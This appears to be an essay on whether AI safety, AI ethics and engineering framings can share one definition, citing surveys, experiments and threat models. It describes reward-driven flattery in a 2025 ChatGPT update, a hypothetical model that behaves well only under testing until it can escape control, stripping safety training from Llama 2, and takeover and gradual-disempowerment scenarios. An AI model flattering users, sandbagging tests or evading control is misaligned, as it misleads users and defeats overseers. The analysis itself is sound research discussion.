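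A survey of researchers also suggests that the communities are distant but not very hostile. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. Those with a technical background worked across disciplines less often and tended to value such research less. Yet many of the technical interviewees criticised their field's habit of reducing complicated harms to a single number. The most common obstacles to studying people were shortages of time, money and participants. The study recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so it probably missed researchers in each field who have no interest in the other.

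### Engineers and the two-camp count

None of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness, a central topic in the engineering framing. About 20% of the disengaged papers do, and at that rate about 12 of the 59 would.

Papers that bridge the fields are mostly about human values. About 31% deal with moral reasoning and 25% with reward modelling, in which developers train a model to predict what people would prefer, compared with about 10% each among disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper might examine whose feedback should count when developers train a chatbot on human feedback. That question matters to people who fear misaligned AI and to people concerned with who gets to decide, but it is less relevant to an engineer working on sensor noise.

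The scoring rule accounts for part of the gap. A paper counts as bridging only if it seriously discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and a report on a new attack has little space for that. Still, robustness is clearly related to fairness. Face-analysis software that fails more often on darker-skinned women is both unreliable for them and discriminatory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study what happens when data change after training. Safety researchers tend to measure the loss of accuracy, while ethics researchers ask whether the system becomes less fair, and the two groups mostly do this work in separate papers.

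Neither study can measure how separate engineers are from people who worry about existential risk, because both put these groups in one camp. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords range from "formal verification" to "existential risk". Their study would count a paper co-written by a software verification specialist and someone who fears extinction as evidence that safety researchers collaborate mostly with each other. It would also not detect if the two had never heard of each other.

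The data also omit many people who apply the three framings. Engineers who certify aircraft software and lawyers who sue over faulty products seldom publish at AI conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research, because they thought it unclear how it differed from other safety work. They acknowledge that it is a natural place to look for links between the fields, so excluding it probably made the fields look further apart.

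### The culture of AI safety

Much of the discussion of existential risk takes place outside conferences. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how researchers worried about this risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, losing some of academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied that ecosystem's web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. They argue that the people involved form an "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows the community's debates online, and takes a job building language models while reading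 safety research on the same forums in her spare time. She then realises that the community behind her career decisions increasingly shapes how companies, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI.

Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed when his exchange, FTX, collapsed that year, but the community survived.

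This account plausibly explains why safety researchers are so well connected in the co-authorship data, since people who met through the same reading groups and forums might later write papers together. It may also explain some of the community's influence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn that a small group with a lot of influence over policy relies heavily on trust and reputation, and may come to think alike. The paper proposes a code under which researchers would publish enough of their evidence for outsiders to challenge it.

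Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied one community, so they cannot show that AI ethics is more open. Their article appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors were openly critical of the AI industry, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* shows. Members of a close-knit community may still be right about the danger, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately.

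### The distraction argument

Roytburg and Miller think one cause of the divide is a disagreement over priorities. Many people in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. They say money, talent and public attention are limited, so whatever goes to an unlikely future disaster is unavailable to people suffering now, many of whom are already marginalised. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, made this case under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

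Limited resources alone do not prove the critics' argument. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on research into discriminatory software. The critics are right if it moves $3 million of this to research on loss of control, but if fear of extinction persuades a new donor to give the $3 million, the research on discrimination loses nothing.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds similar gaps in the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the resulting rush to build AI made people more worried about extinction. Even if the worry did attract investors, it would not follow that anyone did less about present harms. These are good reasons to doubt the argument as critics usually state it, though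 a particular funder or government may still have been distracted.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the items came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

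Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various kinds of harm, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines were also a distraction, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

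| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure, the drop of 0.42, supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop had a p-value of 0.051, just above the threshold. It also did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

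The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants answered after reading only five items. A respondent can also rate both dangers 9 out of 10, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them, so the ratings don't show how people would divide limited time or money.

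For the same reason, the experiments cannot show whether talk of extinction affects grants, newspaper coverage or laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, reaches this conclusion and calls the question still contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

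Recent policy partly supports the critics. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit but kept loss of control, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses but not those for the most powerful models. The American institute fits the argument less well because its 2025 task list left out both bias and loss of control, which suggests the government wanted less regulation of any kind.

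A better test would be to compare foundations that began funding work on extinction risk after 2022 with similar ones that did not, and see whether the first group's spending on present harms fell.

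## Whether one definition of AI safety can cover all three

A foundation that offers grants for "AI safety" has to decide which projects qualify, and a minister who wants advice on the subject has to decide whom to invite. In *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), two philosophers compare three ways of drawing the line. The broad definition takes in any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. The catastrophic definition covers only, or mainly, disasters that future systems might cause. The engineering definition covers work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard analysis, to AI. The three definitions sort research projects differently:

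| Research on | Broad | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether capable agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licences for models that take a lot of computing to train | Yes | Yes | No |
| Classifiers that withstand altered images | Yes | Only if it helps to prevent a catastrophe | Yes |
| Bias in hiring software | Yes | No | Only if it uses engineering methods |
| Redress for people whom AI has already harmed | No | No | No |

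Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but that they often speak and act as if a narrower one were true. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, describes a field that tries to prevent "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

The philosophers ask which definition of "AI safety" would be best, whatever people mean by the phrase now. They judge a definition by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

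### What the central projects have in common

The catastrophic definition does badly on the first test because much of the field's central work, such as research on robustness or on what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, consists of experiments on existing systems and has no special connection with extinction. The engineering definition leaves out Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which is an argument about the future rather than engineering. The broad definition includes all of this work and groups it for the simple reason that it all aims to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that an even broader definition would bring in projects with nothing in common.

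Whether one definition can cover all three framings depends on which projects count as central, and that is part of the disagreement. Someone who thinks the field's whole purpose is to prevent extinction could say that robustness research belongs to it only as a means to that end.

Defining a field by its aims also has the problem that similar work can be classified differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that, under the catastrophic definition, two teams could run similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems would be doing AI safety. Their own definition has a milder form of the same problem. If one company improves how an AI travel agent reads dates to spare customers the wrong ticket, and another does it to sell more subscriptions, only the first is working on safety under their definition, even if both write the same code.

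### Whether the broad definition would reduce harm

For the second test, the philosophers imagine three research communities, each organised around one definition. In the first, funders choose projects solely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and officials consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The other two do the same, but one first excludes everything that does not concern future catastrophes, and the other everything that does not use engineering methods. This could exclude some of the best projects, so the first community should prevent the most harm.

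If funders can rank projects correctly, this is hard to dispute, because the best project on a long list is at least as good as the best one on a shorter list taken from it. Ranking them is the difficulty. Imagine that a funder can pay either for safer hospital software that is certain to save 100 lives, or for research that would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by a millionth of its present level. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put that risk at 0.38% by 2100. With 8 billion people alive, the research would save

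$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0038 \times 0.000001 \approx 30$$

lives in expectation, so the hospital software wins. The AI specialists in the same tournament put the risk at 3%, which gives 240 lives and reverses the order. The figure of a millionth would be a guess too.

Funders may also disagree about how to weigh different people's interests, so "expected harm" does not give them a neutral scale. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) observes that people worried about uncontrollable AI tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while people in AI ethics tend to give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. A funder who gave priority to the most burdened might choose the hospital software under either forecast if it served poor patients. One who counted everybody not yet born would choose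 the research under both.

Under this much uncertainty, a specialised community might do better than one that compares every project with every other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that research on existing systems is much easier to carry out and assess. They use this to argue against the catastrophic definition, but it also suggests that unsure funders would favour projects with measurable results over better projects whose results are harder to measure. People already committed to one hard problem can support slow work on it and know enough to judge each other's results. They can also come to think alike, as critics of AI safety's insularity have warned.

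The comparison between the three communities also depends on work outside the "AI safety" label getting less attention, which may not be true of research on biased software. That research has its own conferences and can attract money under other names. When Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit, the technology secretary said his department dealt with it elsewhere. How much the label matters depends on whether the other bodies working on bias have similar budgets and access to ministers.

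Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that their definition would take resources away from preventing catastrophes. They reply that catastrophe prevention would only lose its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, funders will still choose it, and if it doesn't, as the two philosophers suspect, then giving it priority was making people less safe. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the broad definition excludes catastrophes, but not to someone who doubts that funders can tell which projects prevent more harm.

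The engineering definition has practical advantages that the philosophers hardly discuss. Kasirzadeh argues that lawmakers who treat AI safety as part of safety engineering can regulate observed failures without first settling what a superintelligence would do. Companies would then have to meet measurable standards instead of making speculative pledges about doomsday. She still regards extinction as a legitimate research topic, so she is arguing about emphasis rather than whom to exclude.

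Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms publish in the same places, and that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Neither recommendation follows from the definition alone. Cancer research and heart surgery are both part of medicine but have their own journals and departments, and a broad field of AI safety could be organised the same way.

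### Safety credit for easy work

If "safety" covers every kind of harm, a company can earn a reputation for it by working on the harms that are easiest to address, which critics call safetywashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see the danger mainly in narrow definitions, which let a company talk about distant catastrophes while it resists rules for its present products. But a broad definition also carries this risk, because it gives companies more kinds of work to advertise as safety.

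Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score based on its results on a dozen tests. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability, where a correlation of 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations often used to measure how well models satisfy human preferences. That is higher than the average correlation between pairs of ability tests, which was 0.68. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" score just by training a larger model.

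Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work toward goals that experiments can separate from general ability. Under this definition, companies could not claim safety progress just by making models larger. But it might also exclude improvements in how the travel agent reads dates, because they come with general ability, even though they protect customers from harm. The proposal therefore works better as a rule for crediting safety work than as a definition of the field.

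A single grade can hide a similar problem. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, which included a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety. No company did better than D+ on existential safety. The grades rest mostly on public material, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Someone who sees only the C+ will not learn how much worse Anthropic did on existential safety. The institute also publishes the separate grades, which seems a better remedy than restricting what anyone may call safety.

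### "AI safety on whose terms?"

The last row of the table shows that even the broad definition leaves something out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that justice for people already harmed is separate from preventing harm, as are many questions about power and legitimacy. Research on how to compensate the Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits would count as AI safety only if it also aimed to prevent further harm, for example by making officials more careful. Similarly, a scoring model that harmed nobody could still be illegitimate if the tax office had no authority to use it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard these exclusions as proof that their definition is not too broad to be meaningful.

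They also acknowledge that work within their definition largely takes for granted what counts as harm and that it can be measured. "AI safety on whose terms?" raises the question of who decides. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the article in *Science* in 2023. Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, says they opposed a narrow technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI's risks within the larger social systems around it. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes their warning that people use unchecked technology to enrich and strengthen themselves, regardless of the effect on democracy, justice and other people's rights. They concluded that making AI safe must include protecting those values.

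Lazar and Nelson put threats to democracy and justice at the centre of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include such threats when they cause harm, but leave to other fields the question of who is entitled to power. In practice, it is hard to give more people a say in the terms. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford for researchers from AI safety and AI ethics. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted in its account that community advocacy groups were missing from much work on AI safety, but did not settle what role they should play.

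### A separate name for existential safety

Some people worried about extinction would prefer a separate label. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent example, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans need different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". He also suspected that researchers on bias were stretching the term to shut down work on extinction. Nelson replied that AI safety had always had a broad meaning and that the British government was the one changing it, by narrowing it to future systems.

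Albergotti sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that the American agency that protects workers from physical harm does not also have to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He warned that including controversial subjects such as bias in AI safety could expose work on bioweapons to "toxic political discourse". What happened to the US AI Safety Institute partly supports him. Its mandate covered subjects from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, and in 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it while complaining of censorship. But its new list of tasks left out loss of control as well as discrimination, so a narrower name might not have protected research on extinction.

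Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a more careful case for the term "AI existential safety". He accepts the broad meaning of "AI safety", which for him includes self-driving cars, but wants a distinct name for the most extreme risks within it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he recalled hearing people say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety". They were using the phrase as a euphemism for preventing extinction. The words "existential safety" appear in the full title of *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda about human survival.

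Critch's other reason for a separate name is that existential safety partly resembles ethics. He says people usually use "safety" to mean preventing sudden harm in one place, like a car crash. Humanity might instead be destroyed over several years as many companies, governments and AI systems interfere with one another. Preventing that would require principles for living together, which people usually call ethics.

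In 2020 Critch scored research areas by how much they would help existential safety. Work on holding AI developers and systems accountable got 8 out of 10, fairness got 6, and robustness to unfamiliar conditions got 1. He scored robustness low because progress on it would mostly help companies release more AI sooner, and because researchers in that area seldom think deeply about society and human values. Fairness research, by contrast, shows governments that they can demand more of companies than good performance. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective", but they show that someone who wants a separate name for existential safety can have good reason to support people who work on present harms.

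### Method, actor and outcome

None of the philosophers' three definitions corresponds to the governance framing. The broad and catastrophic definitions specify outcomes to prevent, and the engineering definition specifies a method. The governance framing is about who must prevent, disclose or repair harm. This explains why the broad definition does not easily cover legitimacy and redress, which concern what one party may do to another and what it owes them afterwards.

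Because the framings answer different questions, all three can apply to the same piece of work. For example, a company might test whether its AI travel agent will get around a customer's spending limit. The test is an engineering method, the company has a duty to run it, and the failure it is meant to catch would be a small loss of control. Each framing also depends on the others. Engineers can test for almost anything, so someone has to choose which harms matter. A warning about extinction gives no particular company a reason to pay for precautions, which is the incentive problem that Krueger described. Inspectors can't check compliance with a law that only requires companies to be safe.

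The framings compete when someone uses one of them to define the whole field. Defining AI safety only as engineering excludes Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking. Defining it only as preventing extinction excludes the case of the Dutch parents, and defining it only as institutional duties excludes mathematical work on whether an agent would resist being switched off, because that work imposes no duty on anyone.

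A workable law has to deal with the method, the actor and the outcome together. California's SB 53 specifies an outcome (a catastrophic incident) and the actors (large developers, who must publish plans for managing that risk). It specifies much less about method, because each developer writes its own plan. An engineer and someone worried about extinction could both want to strengthen the provisions on method, even if they disagreed about how likely such an incident was. They might still compete for the same grant, because a foundation that accepts both kinds of work as AI safety has to divide its money between them.

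## Whether present harms and loss of control have common causes

People who think one project could reduce both present harms and loss of control often call the two problems continuous, but they mean different things by this. Some mean that one fault, such as a badly chosen objective, causes small harms now and could cause much larger ones in more capable systems. Others mean that today's harms could add up until society breaks down. A more modest claim is that the same safeguards protect against both problems, whatever their causes. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

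### One fault, small and large harms

A fault is a common cause if removing it would prevent both kinds of harm. Safety engineers have learned not to assume that small and large accidents share causes, because preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP's personal injury rate had been falling, and an independent panel later found that the company had mistaken this for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

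The best candidate for a common cause of present harms and loss of control is a badly chosen objective. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that people who argue that advanced AI will be dangerous often cite systems trained on the wrong reward. Many of these examples come from games, but something similar happened in April 2025 to ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, ChatGPT began to flatter people and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

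OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Suppose an answer scores $q + wa$ in training, where $q$ is its quality, $a$ is the share of users who approve of it, and $w$ is the weight the company gives to approval. Suppose also that an honest answer has a quality of 0.9 and an approval rate of 0.6, while a flattering one has 0.7 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher when $w$ is 0.5, by 1.2 to 1.1. When $w$ is 2, the flattering answer scores higher, by 2.3 to 2.1, so training would favour flattery even though nobody at the company wanted it.

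OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

This case supports one premise of the argument that people could lose control of AI, which is that developers can give a system the wrong objective without noticing. A more capable model might also find more ways to win approval without helping anyone. But the argument also depends on systems avoiding correction and people failing to stop them, and the chatbot did nothing to prevent OpenAI from withdrawing it. Users could also easily spot the flattery and complain about it, which may not be true of other faults.

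The harm from flattery can still be serious. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites documented cases of delusions and suicidal behaviour among people who used chatbots intensively. He says that training for engagement or user approval can make chatbots reinforce harmful beliefs, but he says only that intensive use may be associated with the harm.

Many present harms have causes other than badly chosen objectives. A better objective for the tax office's scoring model would have done little for the Dutch parents, because the benefits law itself required ruinous repayments. Better objectives also would not stop a company from selling software marketed as able to detect criminals from their faces. They would prevent some present harms and make one route to loss of control less likely, but would not solve either problem.

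### Small harms that add up

Harm can also build up when no single answer is bad enough to fail a test. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but after many conversations the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation. A reviewer reading the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Even someone who noticed the person's isolation could not easily tell whether the assistant had caused it or the person had turned to the assistant because they were already lonely.

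Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness, and they do not claim that repeated use is harmful in itself. They want studies that follow users over time. Their argument gives developers a reason to test more than single answers, but it is not evidence that such harms could cause a civilisation to collapse.

Kasirzadeh argues that harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She calls an existential risk "decisive" if the danger is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an "accumulative" existential risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, which builds up from emissions that each seem minor.

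In her 2040 scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals have hacked household devices and linked them into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. People censor themselves because governments, including democratic ones, watch them so closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and financial systems.

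Then an AI-driven cyber-attack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them so divided and distrustful that governments struggle to restore order. Minor faults in AI systems become serious and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

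A healthier society might survive the same blackout. A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that AI adds $h$ points of damage to society each year, and that society repairs a fraction $r$ of the damage already there. If $D_t$ is the damage in year $t$, then

$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)D_t + h,$$

and the damage eventually settles at $h/r$. With 2 new points a year and a repair rate of 20%, it settles at 10 points. If distrust and poverty then cut the repair rate to 5%, damage begins to climb towards 40. In the first year it rises only from 10 to 11.5. But if a shock can cause collapse once damage exceeds 30 points, society reaches that danger zone in the 22nd year, although AI has never added more than 2 points in any year.

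### Losing control without a breakdown

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different gradual process, in which people lose control even though the economy and government keep working. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Governments depend on taxpayers, and on officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

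If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to please its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Culture could change once AI systems produce and choose most of what people read and watch. Each change could speed up the others, for example if companies use their profits to lobby against laws that protect human jobs.

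In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little influence over the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or energy because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and other resources. The three kinds of catastrophe differ as follows:

| | Decisive | Accumulative | Gradual disempowerment |
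|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A superintelligence with harmful goals | Many AI systems that cause separate harms | AI that replaces people in most roles |
| Course | Fast | Slow, then a sudden collapse | Slow throughout |
| Final stage | AI takes over | A shock that society cannot recover from | People can no longer influence what happens |
| Could it happen if every AI system did what its owner asked? | No | Partly | Yes |

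Fixing the kind of objective that produced the flattering chatbot would not prevent gradual disempowerment (the last row of the table), because each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

They may also overrate how much human participation protects people now. Human officials applied the Dutch benefits rule for years while parents lost their homes. But the parents could still vote, sue and talk to journalists, and gradual disempowerment would weaken such remedies.

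### Objections to accumulation

Jedlička objects that both accounts show society drifting towards disaster with almost no effective opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He expects people to resist again, and expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. In the simple model's terms, he thinks growing damage could lead people to raise the repair rate.

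He is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose paper does describe riots, and governments that respond to resistance with more surveillance. But in her account resistance only makes things worse, and she does not explain why it would never succeed.

Jedlička concedes that societies which coped with earlier technologies may have been lucky, and that people could still lose control permanently. He also thinks conflict over AI could turn violent, so resistance might itself do a lot of damage. Kulveit and colleagues would add that strikes work because employers need workers. Studios could not make their programmes without the Hollywood writers, but employers may be able to do without future strikers.

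Another objection is that Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage would be too much. She describes how researchers might set such thresholds but leaves the values to later work. Without them, nobody can tell whether a society has 10 points of damage or 29, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against her hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues at least propose things to measure, including workers' share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A workers' share that stayed near 60% while AI took over more tasks would be evidence against their economic argument.

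The word "existential" is also open to question, because civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one place can disrupt the rest. The pandemic is good evidence that harm spreads, but vaccines developed by researchers in several countries helped most economies recover within a few years. Close connections can therefore speed up recovery as well as collapse.

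Her scenario makes a global catastrophe easy to imagine, but gives less reason to think that survivors could never rebuild. *Gradual Disempowerment* more easily explains how the loss could be permanent, since people would lose the economic and political power they needed to regain control.

### Safeguards that serve all three concerns

People who disagree about causes can often use the same safeguards. If a company records every payment its AI travel agent makes, engineers can calculate how often the agent gets dates wrong, a customer can prove that she never approved a ticket, and researchers worried about loss of control can check whether the agent has bypassed a spending limit. All of them would also want customers to report failures and the company to be able to stop the agent halfway through a booking. When an update made ChatGPT flatter users in 2025, their complaints and OpenAI's ability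 to withdraw the update limited the harm.

Studying what happens inside a model could also help with both kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt whether tests of behaviour alone can detect deception. Such tests may also miss discrimination, if discrimination depends on how a model reached its decision. A lender's model might approve equal numbers of men and women in a test and still treat being a woman as a reason for refusal.

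Switching off a system is less useful against gradual harms, because they do not come from a single system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that gradual loss of control involves many AI systems and no single defining event. Much of the protection would therefore have to come later, for example by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

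The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, broadly the ability to adapt to harm that nobody predicted, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. A later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. In the simple model, greater resilience means a higher repair rate, which helps with harms that build up but would not help much after a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh therefore wants two kinds of oversight: central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, and separate bodies that monitor how harms add up across sectors.

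### Safeguards that conflict

A safeguard against one harm can cause another. Companies use toxicity filters to block abusive language, but Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A filter that uses such a classifier might therefore block a larger share of harmless posts in that dialect. Making the filter stricter would catch more abuse but also block more harmless posts.

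Developers can reduce this conflict with better labels, which would make the filter fairer without requiring the company to tolerate more abuse. The people who labelled the training tweets were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English.

The conflict between robustness and privacy is harder to avoid. A hospital might want an image classifier that withstands deliberately altered scans and does not reveal whose scans it was trained on. In 2019 Liwei Song and colleagues found that training a classifier to withstand such alterations could make it much easier to work out whether a particular image was in the training data. By one measure, an attacker's advantage over random guessing rose by up to 4.5 times.

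Developers can protect patients with differential privacy, which usually means adding random noise during training so that the model depends very little on any one person's data. But Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2022) proved, for a simple classification problem, that this noise makes it even harder to learn a robust model, and that the difficulty grows with the number of features in each example. The proof covers only one training method, and another might do better. Robustness to corrupted data, on the other hand, can help privacy. Samuel Hopkins and colleagues (2022) showed how to turn statistical methods with this kind of robustness into private ones.

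People also disagree about open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave. Anyone can download and run such a model, so independent researchers can look for bias or dangerous behaviour without the developer's permission, and smaller companies and countries depend less on a few American firms. However, the developer cannot take back the copies or see how people use them. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

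Publishing a model's weights makes independent scrutiny easier but gives up two shared safeguards, monitoring and the ability to stop a system. Whether the scrutiny or the safeguards matter more depends on how dangerous the model is and how much people trust its developer. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models because there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions. A developer could instead let approved researchers study the weights on its own computers, but it would then decide who had access.

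Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. To detect the slow harm Li and colleagues describe, a company might have to keep years of intimate conversations, which could then leak or be used to manipulate the user.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments respond to job losses by taxing AI companies and paying citizens an income, people will depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. The income would protect people from poverty, but they would have less power to resist a government that later cut it.

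### When small failures give no warning

Some people find continuity between present harms and loss of control reassuring. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the argument that people will develop advanced AI gradually and build safety controls along the way. This approach works best if small failures come first and reveal the faults that would cause large ones.

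Suppose a proportion $q$ of failures are catastrophic and failures happen in random order. On average, $(1-q)/q$ smaller failures will come before the first catastrophe. If one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic, engineers will have an average of 999 earlier failures to learn from. But if a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, testing will reveal none of these failures. If it instead behaves well in both tests and ordinary use until it has a good chance of escaping control, its failures no longer come in random order, and the first could be catastrophic.

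Researchers have not found a system that behaves this way over long periods. Current models, including GPT-6 Astra, still misbehave in tests, so small failures give some warning for now.

Gradual disempowerment might happen without the usual warnings, because it doesn't require anything to fail. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which the economy grows quickly and public services improve while people lose influence. Neither incident reports nor tests of individual products would reveal this.

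Even a clear failure is useful only if people can still act on it. After the flattering update, OpenAI still controlled ChatGPT, so it could withdraw the model and add tests for flattery. If people permanently lost control of a system, they could not use what they learned to correct it. Developers can practise shutting down a model in advance, but if the model doesn't try to resist, they learn only that the switch works.

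## How a lifecycle, socio-technical analysis works

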